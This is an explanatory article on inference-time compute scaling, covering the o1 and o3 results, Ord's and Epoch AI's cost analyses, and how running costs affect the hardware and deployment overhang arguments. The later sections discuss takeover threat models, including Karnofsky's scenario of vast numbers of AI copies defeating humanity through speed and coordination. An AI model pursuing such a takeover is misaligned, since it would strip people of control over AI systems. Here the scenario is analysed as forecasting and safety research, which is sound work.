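# Inference-time compute scaling and the hardware-versus-algorithm debate

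## What inference scaling is and what the hardware overhang argument says

Inference scaling means getting better results from an AI model by running more computation each time someone uses it. Without changing the model, a developer can let it write out a longer line of reasoning, have it try the same problem many times, or divide the work among several copies. The practice became central to AI development in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that scored higher the longer it worked on each question.

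Inference scaling bears on a dispute that began long before today's language models (systems that learn to write by predicting huge amounts of text). Researchers disagreed about whether progress toward human-level AI was limited by computer chips or by ideas. If ideas are the limit, chips may pile up in the meantime. When the ideas arrive, there may be far more computing power in the world than the new AI needs, and enormous numbers of copies could start running at once. Writers on AI call that surplus a hardware overhang. The argument assumes that advanced AI will need little computing power to run, whereas inference scaling improves AI by using more computing power each time it runs.

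### Where the compute goes

"Compute" means computation, measured by the number of arithmetic operations. Developers of language models use it in three stages. Pre-training comes first and has usually taken the most. In this stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the correct prediction slightly more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL) training, the model produces whole answers and the procedure rewards the ones that succeed. Inference is running the finished model on a task.

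The debate arises because developers pay for training once but pay for inference on every task. Suppose training costs T, users bring N tasks, and each task costs i to run. The average cost per task is then T/N + i. More tasks reduce T/N but leave i unchanged. A $100 million training run spread over a billion tasks adds ten cents to each. Spending an extra dollar on inference for each of those tasks adds a billion dollars in total, or two billion if usage doubles.

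The separation is not complete, because more pre-training usually goes with a larger model, which costs more to run. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose essays started much of the recent argument, acknowledged this in a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. But he said that a developer who gets the same improvement from inference pays the full increase in cost every time the model is used.

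Ord explains the choice by comparing the model to an employee. Pre-training is like sending the employee through high school, university and perhaps graduate school, and inference is like the time they then get for each job. A plain language model asked for a client report has to write it in a single pass, like an employee given ten minutes. With a hundred or a thousand minutes, it can draft, criticise and rearrange the report, then hand over only the final version. The analogy also fits the costs, because an employer benefits from the schooling on every job but has to pay for the extra hours each time.

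A reasoning model can use those extra hours in several ways. The simplest is to produce a longer chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, RL training taught the model to break hard steps into easier ones, catch its own mistakes and change approach when stuck. A longer chain takes more time because the process is serial, with each token depending on the tokens before it.

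Repeated attempts can run in parallel, so with enough chips a thousand take little longer than one. The difficulty is choosing among them. On AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt each. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when OpenAI ranked 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidates, picked 50 partly by running them against tests, and scored 213 points. Submitting 50 at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed, the system scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without a selection strategy, because the contest's grader scored every submission.

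Parallel agents are a more organised version of the same idea. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, such as a code editor or a search engine, so that it can act, look at the result and act again. Several agents can work on different parts of a job or check one another's work, while another combines the results. How much this helps depends on how well the job can be divided.

### The o1 charts and the price of o3

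OpenAI published two charts with o1 showing its accuracy on AIME with one attempt per problem. One plots accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. In both, accuracy rises in a roughly straight line, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor.

Because the compute axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that accuracy A and compute C are related by A = a + b log₁₀ C, where b is the number of percentage points gained from a tenfold increase in compute. Solving for compute gives C = 10^((A − a)/b). If b were 20, a gain of 20 points would take ten times as much compute, 40 points a hundred times and 60 points a thousand times. Steady gains therefore need exponentially more compute. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Ord, 2025) contrasts this with the usual chart of Moore's law, the long-running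 growth in the number of transistors on a chip, where the vertical axis is the logarithmic one. The straight line on that chart makes exponential progress look modest, while the one on the o1 charts makes logarithmic progress look healthy.

One would also expect compute to grow exponentially under brute force, meaning the same basic approach tried over and over. For comparison, Ord cites the 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys*, which ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Between about 20% and 80% solved, its curves also look straight on a logarithmic axis. This could happen without any gain in skill. A problem that the model gets right once in a hundred tries needs roughly a hundred tries, and one that it gets right once in a thousand needs roughly a thousand. If a benchmark has about as many problems at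 each tenfold step in difficulty, every tenfold increase in attempts solves about the same number of new ones.

So a straight line on such a chart is not enough to tell skilled reasoning from brute force. Ord guessed that o1 does better than brute force, but he thought the published charts, which have no numbers on their compute axes, gave little evidence either way. The table at the end of OpenAI's announcement gives a bit more evidence. GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, scored 9% on AIME with one attempt and only 13% with a vote over 64 attempts, far below o1's score with one attempt. This suggests that o1 does better than brute force but doesn't settle the question, because voting fails whenever a wrong answer is the most popular one, and the comparison does not hold compute equal.

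Ord would rather see whole curves of performance against compute for old and new models, over overlapping ranges of compute, alongside curves for brute force and human performance. If a new model's curve only shifts left, the model needs less compute by a constant factor for the same performance, which is a small gain when compute needs grow exponentially. A steeper curve, or one that levels off higher, would impress him more. His example from older AI is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. The compute needed still grows exponentially with search depth, but the exponent halves.

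OpenAI's preview of its o3 reasoning model in December 2024 drew wide attention to the price of inference. The model was tested on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, on which GPT-4o had scored 5%. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles in a lower-compute setting and 87.5% in one that used about 172 times the compute.

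The foundation did not publish a price for the expensive setting at launch, but Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cheaper setting had cost $6,677 on 400 public puzzles. Multiplying that by 172 and dividing by 400 gives about $2,900 a puzzle, in line with the $3,000 that Ord and others quote. ARC Prize has since applied later OpenAI prices, and its table now lists $4,560 for the private puzzles. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

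In the expensive setting, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of 6. It did not think longer on each attempt, since ARC Prize's token counts for the private puzzles work out at roughly 56,000 tokens per attempt in both settings. The time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 minutes to 13.8. The score went up by about 12 points for 172 times the compute.

Even so, ARC Prize denied that brute force explained the result, arguing that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 there. It described o3 as searching through possible chains of thought for one that solves the puzzle, but admitted that it was speculating because the design was undisclosed. Ord was more cautious, because the published chart didn't compare o1 and o3 at the same cost per task and OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. He thought o3's points probably lay on a better curve than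 o1's, but that the jump in score was a poor guide to the pace of progress. Using rates from the research group Epoch AI, he estimated that costs fell about fourfold a year, as algorithms cut the compute needed about threefold and compute itself became 1.4 times cheaper. At that pace, a thousandfold gap in cost would take around five years to close. He warned that the rates came from training and might not apply to inference.

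The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. The Decoder, a news site, reported that it scored 41% at low compute and 53% at medium compute in ARC Prize's tests.

### Chips or ideas

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, summarize a hardware-based argument, made by writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, that human-level AI is likely before 2060. The argument is that hardware will keep improving until processing power beyond that of the human brain is cheap, and that somebody will then probably write the software for human-level AI within about two decades.

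Critics mostly dispute the second step, because having fast hardware does not tell anyone how to build an intelligent machine. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of a talk the two gave that year, Sandberg (2010) reports that better hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software often brought larger gains. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a remotely comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suspected a bottleneck that more money would not relieve, because insights are rare, experiments have to wait for the results of others, and 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 working for ten.

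*Computing overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, supports this side by citing a standard production-planning problem that became 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003, about 1,000-fold from hardware and 43,000-fold from algorithms. However, this is only one well-defined problem, and speeding up a known calculation is not much like finding out how to build a general intelligence.

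The best-known argument for the hardware side is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods able to exploit more computation win in the end, by a large margin. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats o1 as another example, because Sutton's lesson covered search as well as learning, and RL training had provided a simple way to put search into a language model. ARC Prize took o3 as support for the opposite view: "Further progress is about new ideas." Both views are partly right, since the training method was itself a new idea and it provided a new way to turn computing power into results.

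### The hardware overhang

Sandberg's odd conclusion from the dispute was that pessimists about software should expect human-level AI to arrive late but suddenly. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford. They will have little left over for more copies, and growth from there will be only as fast as hardware improves. If ideas are the bottleneck, hardware will have improved beyond what the AI needs by the time it is built, so its makers can immediately run many copies, or faster ones. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang".

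The term spread from there. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, uses it for the case in which, when human-level software appears, there is already enough computing power to "run vast numbers of copies at great speed". Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, call it a computing overhang, and suggest that the AI population could quickly outgrow the human one. Put as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

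1. Computing power keeps accumulating, whether or not anyone knows how to build human-level AI.
2. The missing software arrives late.
3. By then, one human-level AI needs only a small share of the existing chips.
4. The owners of the other chips can turn them over to copies of it at once.
5. So the change is abrupt: soon after there is one such AI, there are a great many.

Premise 4 holds better over weeks than over years. Bostrom notes that a project can rent more computers, so doubling its budget doubles the number of copies it can run. But as digital workers take up more of the world's chips, buyers bid up their price until running one more copy costs about as much as that copy earns.

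A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, questioned the idea of a hardware surplus, asking why developers would not already be using a lot of hardware if it is cheap, useful and can partly substitute for good software. Another participant answered that the ability to use hardware might jump suddenly, but conceded that the jump would itself need explaining. One version of the overhang argument survives this objection because it does not require idle chips. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy, so the chips used for training can then run many copies at once. One estimate in the essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* is several hundred million copies for a year.

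Inference scaling bears on premise 3. The early statements of the argument mostly treat the running cost of a human-level AI as a fixed quantity that growing hardware will eventually overtake. But the running cost of a reasoning model can be varied, and the model performs best when that cost is high. If a model first reaches human level at a thousand times its ordinary inference compute, a given stock of chips can run only a thousandth as many copies at that level as at ordinary compute. Bostrom noted that a system that runs on a personal computer could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, while one that needs a supercomputer would be far more expensive to multiply. AI Impacts' short reference page *Hardware overhang* describes the alternative, in which the first powerful AI is very expensive to run and therefore stays rare. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*,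 expects a similar outcome if developers keep rapidly scaling up the compute they use to serve customers, and says the first human-level models would then have less impact on the world.

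## How much recent progress was bought by spending more at inference

The o1 charts plot the effects of RL training and of longer reasoning separately, but a reasoning model's higher score reflects both. Only the longer reasoning has to be paid for again on every task, so it matters how much of the gain comes from it.

### Splitting one step in two

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) tries to separate the gain from RL from the gain from writing more tokens in a single step, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 to its first reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7. (Sonnet 3.6 is the popular name for the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5.) Using benchmark data from Epoch AI, Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, and the points lie close to a straight line. He followed the line back to the number of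 tokens that Sonnet 3.6 used. The older model's score is a little below the line there, and that gap is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from writing more tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer chains | Share from inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
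| OTIS Mock AIME (practice AIME papers) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longer chains were about 30 times as long, so the 28-point gain took about 30 times as much compute on every question. The AIME figure is the least certain. Scores there start near zero, and a straight line cannot continue below that, but when Ord fitted an S-shaped curve instead, the gain from RL was still much smaller than the gain from inference. He also had to assume that Sonnet 3.7 started from Sonnet 3.6. If Anthropic started from a better model, part of the gain he credits to RL came from that model, and the inference share is even larger.

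Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had already studied the same pair of models and attributed about half of the improvement to RL and half to inference. They credited RL with the entire gain from Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode switched off. But even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as Sonnet 3.6. Ho and Berg mentioned this as a source of uncertainty, whereas Ord attributed the gain from the extra output to inference.

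The doubling explains much of the disagreement, though probably not all of it. Judging by the slopes of Ord's lines, doubling the tokens adds nearly 6 points on MATH, about 4 on GPQA and 9 on the mock AIME. Crediting those points to RL would cut the inference share to roughly 66%, 45% and 73%, respectively.

Either way, labeling the larger part of the improvement "inference" gives inference slightly too much credit. As the previous section described, GPT-4o gained only four points on AIME from a vote over 64 attempts. A model without the RL training gets little from a budget thirty times as large, so the gain requires both the training and the larger budget. Ord's split still establishes that a developer must pay for extra inference on each task to get most of the improvement.

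### Why more RL was cheap, and when it stops being cheap

Sonnet 3.7 had only an initial amount of RL training. To estimate the effect of more, Ord returns to the two o1 charts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, extra inference lifts the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while extra RL lifts it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. That figure is rounded, and the scores he reads off the chart give a little over 4,000.

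As a rule of thumb, multiplying RL compute by R improves performance as much as multiplying inference compute by the square root of R, so ten times the RL compute has about the same effect as three times the tokens. OpenAI's later charts fit this. The AIME score rose from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in RL compute from early o1 to o3. With about ten times o1's RL compute, o3 matches o1's score using roughly a third of the tokens. GPT-5 uses about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, but this is weaker support because Ord had to guess that GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute.

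Developers could accept such a poor rate because they started with so little RL. If pre-training costs 1 and RL costs r, training costs 1 + r in total. In Ord's example, r was 0.01 for o1 and 0.1 for o3. Ten times as much RL therefore raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1, an increase of 9%, and gave OpenAI an improvement that would otherwise have required tripling the cost of every answer. Another tenfold increase takes the total from 1.1 to 2, which is still a fair price. But RL then costs as much as pre-training, and the next tenfold increase takes the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times as much. After that, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by nearly ten.

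xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that the company had already reached the point where the two are equal. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. By his estimate, RL compute had by then grown about a millionfold while total training cost had at most doubled. Another millionfold is what he thinks it would take to match the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next. Each of those jumps used about 100 times the pre-training compute. Two earlier estimates equate that with 1,000 times the inference, and by the square-root rule 1,000 times the inference equals a million times the RL.

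Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL pays off largely by letting models make use of longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000x figure. The slopes come from a handful of points on charts whose axes originally had no numbers. (Ord has since found a version with relative numbers, which confirms the hundredfold ranges but adds no points.) More importantly, the slope depends on the algorithm. In one study of RL scaling, each tenfold increase in compute improved a newer recipe more than twice as much as it improved GRPO, a widely used RL method. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the result may not hold at their scale. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost, and that training tasks have probably improved a lot since.

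This objection seriously weakens the 10,000x figure. If RL's slope doubled, scaling RL would work as well as scaling inference, and 100 times the compute would do what Ord says takes 10,000 times. The cost arithmetic still holds, because once RL makes up most of the total cost, doing ten times as much RL costs nearly ten times as much with any algorithm. A better algorithm gets more out of each step, so its gains count as progress from ideas.

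### What a fixed budget buys over time

Ord's split compares the token counts of two models a few months apart. Over a longer period, token prices fall and newer models often need fewer tokens, so using more tokens doesn't necessarily mean spending more. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured progress in dollars. They collected the lowest token prices on Artificial Analysis, a site that compares AI models, from Internet Archive snapshots saved between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. This gave 138 prices covering 93 models for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices covering 19 models for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

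Their first regression estimates how the price of a given score changes:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

Here t is time, and logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The estimates use only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. The price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on the mock AIME. On SWE-bench Verified the estimated factor was 4.7, but there were so few models that the 90% interval includes the possibility that the price didn't fall.

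Part of that fall happened because competition reduced profit margins. To exclude this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models with downloadable weights, which any company can host and which therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Chips get about 30% cheaper a year for the same performance, and dividing out that improvement leaves a factor of roughly 3 a year for algorithms.

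The cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, while the cost of matching an older score fell.

A second pair of regressions estimates how much of the progress was associated with higher spending. One fits logit(score) to time alone. The other adds log(price), so its time trend shows how fast scores rise at constant price. On GPQA Diamond, the trend drops from 1.30 to 0.68 a year, so about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. The drop is smaller on the mock AIME, from 2.60 to 2.20, and on SWE-bench Verified, from 1.10 to 0.89. These are correlations, and they depend on which models are included. Among the seven models that set GPQA records, controlling for price does not change the trend, but seven models are too few to separate the effects of price and time.

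Ord's AIME estimate and that of Gundlach and colleagues can both be right, even though Ord credits inference with 92% of the gain and they link only about 15% of it to spending. The share linked to spending depends on how much a given increase in spending helps and on how much spending increased. The regression finds a stronger effect of price on AIME (a coefficient of 1.5) than on GPQA (0.57), which agrees with Ord that AIME scores respond strongly to extra thinking. But prices rose much more slowly in the AIME sample. Dividing each benchmark's drop in the time trend by its price coefficient gives the rate of increase, which was about four times as high for GPQA on a logarithmic scale.

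Scores at a fixed price also improved very quickly on AIME. After about three months, a model costing $0.10 to run on the benchmark could match one that had cost $1.00. A model may need 30 times the tokens to reach a score this spring, but a newer one may reach the same score next winter for less than the old model cost. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL improved AIME and SWE-bench scores in ways that do not directly raise the cost of inference. Their view is closer to Ho and Berg's than to Ord's.

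### Is AI getting more expensive than people?

Benchmarks like these have a fixed set of questions, but much of what people now want from AI is longer work. METR, which tests AI agents, measures the length of task a model completes half the time, called its time horizon. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, and in December 2025 Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether costs were growing even faster. If tasks get three times longer each year and cost three times more, AI's cost relative to human labour stays the same. If costs grow faster than that, record time horizons become, like Formula 1, a display of what engineers can do when cost doesn't matter.

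Ord used a METR chart of several models' time horizons against the amount spent per task, dividing cost by time horizon to get each model's cost per hour of human work. On the same chart, a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. Each model has a "sweet spot" where its hourly rate is lowest, and the lowest rates ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Past the sweet spot, the curves flatten and the rate climbs. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour where its plateau began. GPT-5 rose from about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half, for work that fails half the time. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of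 o1, which may have made them several times too high.

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) argues that inference spending can rise either because a model does bigger jobs or because it costs more relative to a person doing the same job. Suppose one model does a one-hour job for $4 and its successor does an eight-hour job for $32. The bill is eight times larger, but if a person charges $120 an hour, both models cost about 3% of what the person would. Greenblatt would call it inference scaling only when this cost ratio rises. Gains from raising the ratio run out as it approaches 1, while gains from bigger jobs at the same ratio can be repeated. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, with exceptions such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical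 Olympiad. He had no measurements for this, and the curves in his post are invented illustrations.

In the discussion below the post, Ord granted that there may be a harmless kind of inference scaling and a worrying one, but doubted that Greenblatt had correctly distinguished the two. He pointed out that o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5 on METR's curves when tokens are few, so OpenAI's newer models do not beat the older ones at every budget. Greenblatt replied, and Ord agreed, that the curves come from cutting agents off early and so do not show the best a model could do if it planned for a small budget.

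A later reply to Ord used METR's individual runs instead of those curves. It estimated each run's cost from its token count and list prices, then looked at tasks that a model had completed and that were close in length to the model's time horizon. For current frontier models, the typical ratio of model cost to human cost on these tasks was about 3%, and it had not risen as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. The same analysis capped spending on each task at a fraction of the human cost and counted anything over the cap as a failure. The time horizon doubled about every three months both with no cap and with a cap of one thirty-second of the human cost.

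The reply also explains why Ord's rates came out so high. His method divides the budget a model needs to reach a time horizon by that time horizon. But successes on tasks of four hours or more help push GPT-5's measured time horizon towards two hours, and the budget has to be large enough to pay for them, so the method in effect divides the price of a four-hour job by less than two hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, whereas Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10. Across models, the overestimate ranged from 9 to 64 times, a spread wide enough to create or hide a trend.

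The 3% figure covers only successes, and among tasks of a given length, a model probably succeeds on the ones that happen to be cheap. Including failures raises the ratio for o1 and o3, which spend heavily on failed attempts, but does not produce an upward trend. METR also ran different models with different supporting software, and its data did not separate input tokens from the more expensive output tokens. These problems make the exact percentage uncertain. METR's data are still better evidence about the trend than Ord's, because they compare what models spent on a task with what a person would have cost on the same task.

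Greenblatt's definition also helps interpret the 3- to 18-fold yearly rise in running costs that Gundlach and colleagues found. A time horizon that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, so on METR's tasks, costs could grow just as fast without changing the cost ratio. But GPQA questions do not get longer, so when the record-holder costs several times more to run on the same questions, its cost ratio has risen. This also counts as inference scaling under that definition.

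Ord has since asked whether a model gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the hours. On METR's chart the human line is straight, because a person needs about eight times as long for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. The models gain faster at first, with some time horizons growing as the fifth power of spending or more, and then level off. Larger models do not necessarily need fewer tokens. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested a family of small DeepSeek reasoning models on arithmetic and algorithmic problems. The larger models solved bigger problems, but the number of tokens grew with problem size in much the same way for all of them.

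### Chips, ideas and the next few years

The best scores at any given time are due in large part to heavy use of hardware, but over time algorithmic progress has done more than hardware to make those scores affordable. The line between the two is blurred because Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as algorithmic progress. Distillation trains a cheap model to copy an expensive one, which someone must first pay to run.

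Ord expects the balance to shift further towards ideas. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a forum discussion from February, he estimated that growing compute will contribute roughly half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, though he does not mean that progress itself will be half as fast. High-quality text for pre-training is running out, RL is losing the advantage of starting from low spending, and growing inference costs limit how many people can afford the best models. He saw room for perhaps two more tenfold increases in RL, so he expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Even then, he added, the slowing might not appear in METR's trend, because METR does not try to keep costs down. He also left open the possibility that someone will find a new way to turn compute into ability, as happened with RL.

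Inference scaling may continue for longer than this suggests. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argued in November that inference scaling has probably sped up AI progress, and that some newer models keep improving when they get more compute per task than they ever used in training. Tillman expects teams of agents and better handling of long contexts to extend this. If AI costs 3% as much as a person, a developer could spend about thirty times as much per task before the two cost the same, which is about as large an increase as the one behind Sonnet 3.7's gains on MATH. Once AI cost as much as a person, developers would need cheaper computation or better methods to go further at the same price.

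## Does inference scaling shrink the hardware overhang?

### Copies on the training chips

Inference scaling bears most directly on the deployment overhang, the version of the argument in which the chips that trained a model go on to run copies of it. As premises:

1. Training a human-level model takes far more compute than running one copy of it.
2. When training ends, the developer still has the chips and can switch them to running copies.
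3. One copy does about as much useful work as a person, and a million copies do about a million times as much.
4. So the developer commands an enormous workforce almost at once.

Holden Karnofsky makes a similar argument in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, the source of the earlier estimate of several hundred million copies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated "millions". The two figures differ by a factor of roughly a hundred, so neither deserves much weight as a forecast.

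If the chips perform H operations per second and each copy needs c, they can run H/c copies. Inference scaling raises c. Ord considers a hundredfold increase. The same chips could then run only 1% as many copies as they could of an equally capable model that gained its ability through pre-training, or the same number of copies at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei expects AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and a hundredfold slowdown would eliminate that advantage.

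The 1% figure probably overstates the loss. An equally capable pre-trained model would be larger, so each copy would also need more compute to run. Developers usually increase model size and training data together, in which case a hundred times the pre-training compute makes a model about ten times larger. The number of copies would then differ by a factor closer to ten than a hundred.

Higher running costs also weaken a feedback loop. A developer whose AI copies cost much less than human workers can put the profits into more chips and run more copies. Ord thinks the first human-level systems may instead cost more than the people they could replace, at least for a while. Policymakers could then see the systems demonstrated, and safety researchers could study them, before they transformed the economy. On METR's tasks, the typical cost today is about 3% of what a person would cost, so a hundredfold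 increase would bring it to three times the human cost.

*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, applies the same reasoning to Karnofsky's scenario, in which a huge population of human-level AIs defeats humanity through speed and coordination. It calculates that a hundred million copies of OpenAI's o3 preview would cost $300 billion a day if each did one ARC-AGI puzzle daily, at about $3,000 per puzzle in the expensive setting. The post predicts that frontier models will cost about a thousand times more to deploy than people had assumed. It reports becoming less worried about vast numbers of fast AIs but slightly more worried about a few that are smarter than any person.

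### How long the handicap lasts

The same post puts the fall in inference costs at about tenfold a year. At that rate a thousandfold handicap disappears in three years.

Epoch AI makes this objection to Ord with better data. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold over eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, in general, the cost of reaching a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. The savings come from better training, more concise reasoning, cheaper chips, and software that produces each token with less computation.

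If the cost of a given ability falls r-fold each year, a k-fold handicap lasts log k / log r years. A 100-fold handicap therefore lasts 2.9 years if the cost falls fivefold a year and 2 years if it falls tenfold. This assumes that the developer's stock of chips stays constant. If the stock also doubles every year, the number of copies recovers in 2 years at the fivefold rate and about a year and a half at the tenfold rate.

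The fall in cost could also slow down. Epoch AI suspects that models below some size cannot be strong general agents, however well they are trained, and notes that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle. Small models also do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the measured trend may overstate how fast costs are falling. The cost of a human-level agent might fall more slowly than the cost of answering a set of mathematics questions.

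Epoch AI is probably right that the handicap is temporary. But the deployment overhang argument is about suddenness, and even two years is long compared with the days or weeks it takes to move chips from training to serving customers. In that time, other developers can catch up and governments can react. The delay would matter much less if the first human-level model deployed were already cheap to run.

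### When the developer spends the inference itself

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, expected this in a reply to the LessWrong post. On this view, a model like o1 is valuable largely as a source of training examples for its successor, and less as a product to sell access to. When o1 reaches a right answer after many false starts, the developer can cut out the false starts and train the next model on the clean solution. The next model then reaches such answers sooner and can use long searches for harder problems.

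Gwern expects developers to work this way because search gives quick gains and then levels off. For decades, chess programs could examine more positions than a grandmaster but still lost, because most of those positions were not worth examining. After a certain point, improving the model that guides the search helps more than searching longer. So if a model costs a thousand times the usual amount to deploy, its developer has a reason to hold it back and keep training until a better successor costs a hundred times the usual amount to run, then ten times, then no more than usual.

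If this works, the effect on the overhang reverses. When the extra inference happens each time users run the model, c goes up and the chips run fewer copies. When the developer runs it during training instead, the training cluster H gets larger while c stays low, so the chips can run more copies of the finished model than before.

The best precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind that learned the board game Go without studying human games. Ord describes its training as iterated distillation and amplification:

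1. Start with a neural network, M₀, that looks at a board and gives two outputs: which moves look promising and who is likely to win. At first its weights are random.
2. Amplify it. A search procedure calls M₀ thousands of times to look ahead from each position, so M₀ with search plays better than M₀ alone. This version plays 25,000 games against itself.
3. Distil the result. Further training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the player who actually won. The new network, M₁, now makes at a glance many of the choices that M₀ needed a search to find.
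4. Use M₁ to guide the next round of search, and repeat.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. Its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, was then 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The version that beat Lee was rated 3,739, and the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

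Both sides can cite those last numbers. Training had produced a network that could play at a professional level with only one pass per move, but superhuman play still depended on search. By the standard Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Gwern answers that a little search is enough to make the network superhuman, and that this takes little compute.

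Ord doubts that the method carries over easily to language models. The gains might level off after a few rounds, each round might need a larger model or take too long, and the engineering might take years. The method might also work only in mathematics and programming. Go provides a perfect signal because every game has a winner. Proofs and programs can provide something similar, but most work, such as writing a business plan, cannot. In October 2025 Ord was also cautious because no developer had visibly made the full loop work for language models, though OpenAI had reportedly trained o3 on the output of many o1 runs. Gwern also allowed that o1-style training might be a trick that raises benchmark scores only once.

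The evidence from 2026 supports the distillation half of the loop. Epoch AI treats training smaller models on a frontier model's reasoning as ordinary practice, and notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. The amount of reasoning that models can do in a single pass, without writing anything out, also seems to be growing exponentially, although Epoch AI does not attribute this to RL and thinks it may depend on larger models. These changes make existing abilities cheaper to use, but they do not show that a language model can keep improving over hundreds of rounds as AlphaGo Zero did. Even so, cheap copies of an expensive model are enough to bring back a good part of the deployment overhang, a little later than in the original argument.

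### Unused ability in existing models

Chips can also produce a jump in capability without a new model. An existing model may have abilities that appear only when someone gives it more inference compute or organises that compute better. People call this an elicitation overhang. Once someone finds a better way to organise the compute, anyone with access to the model and enough chips can use that method immediately.

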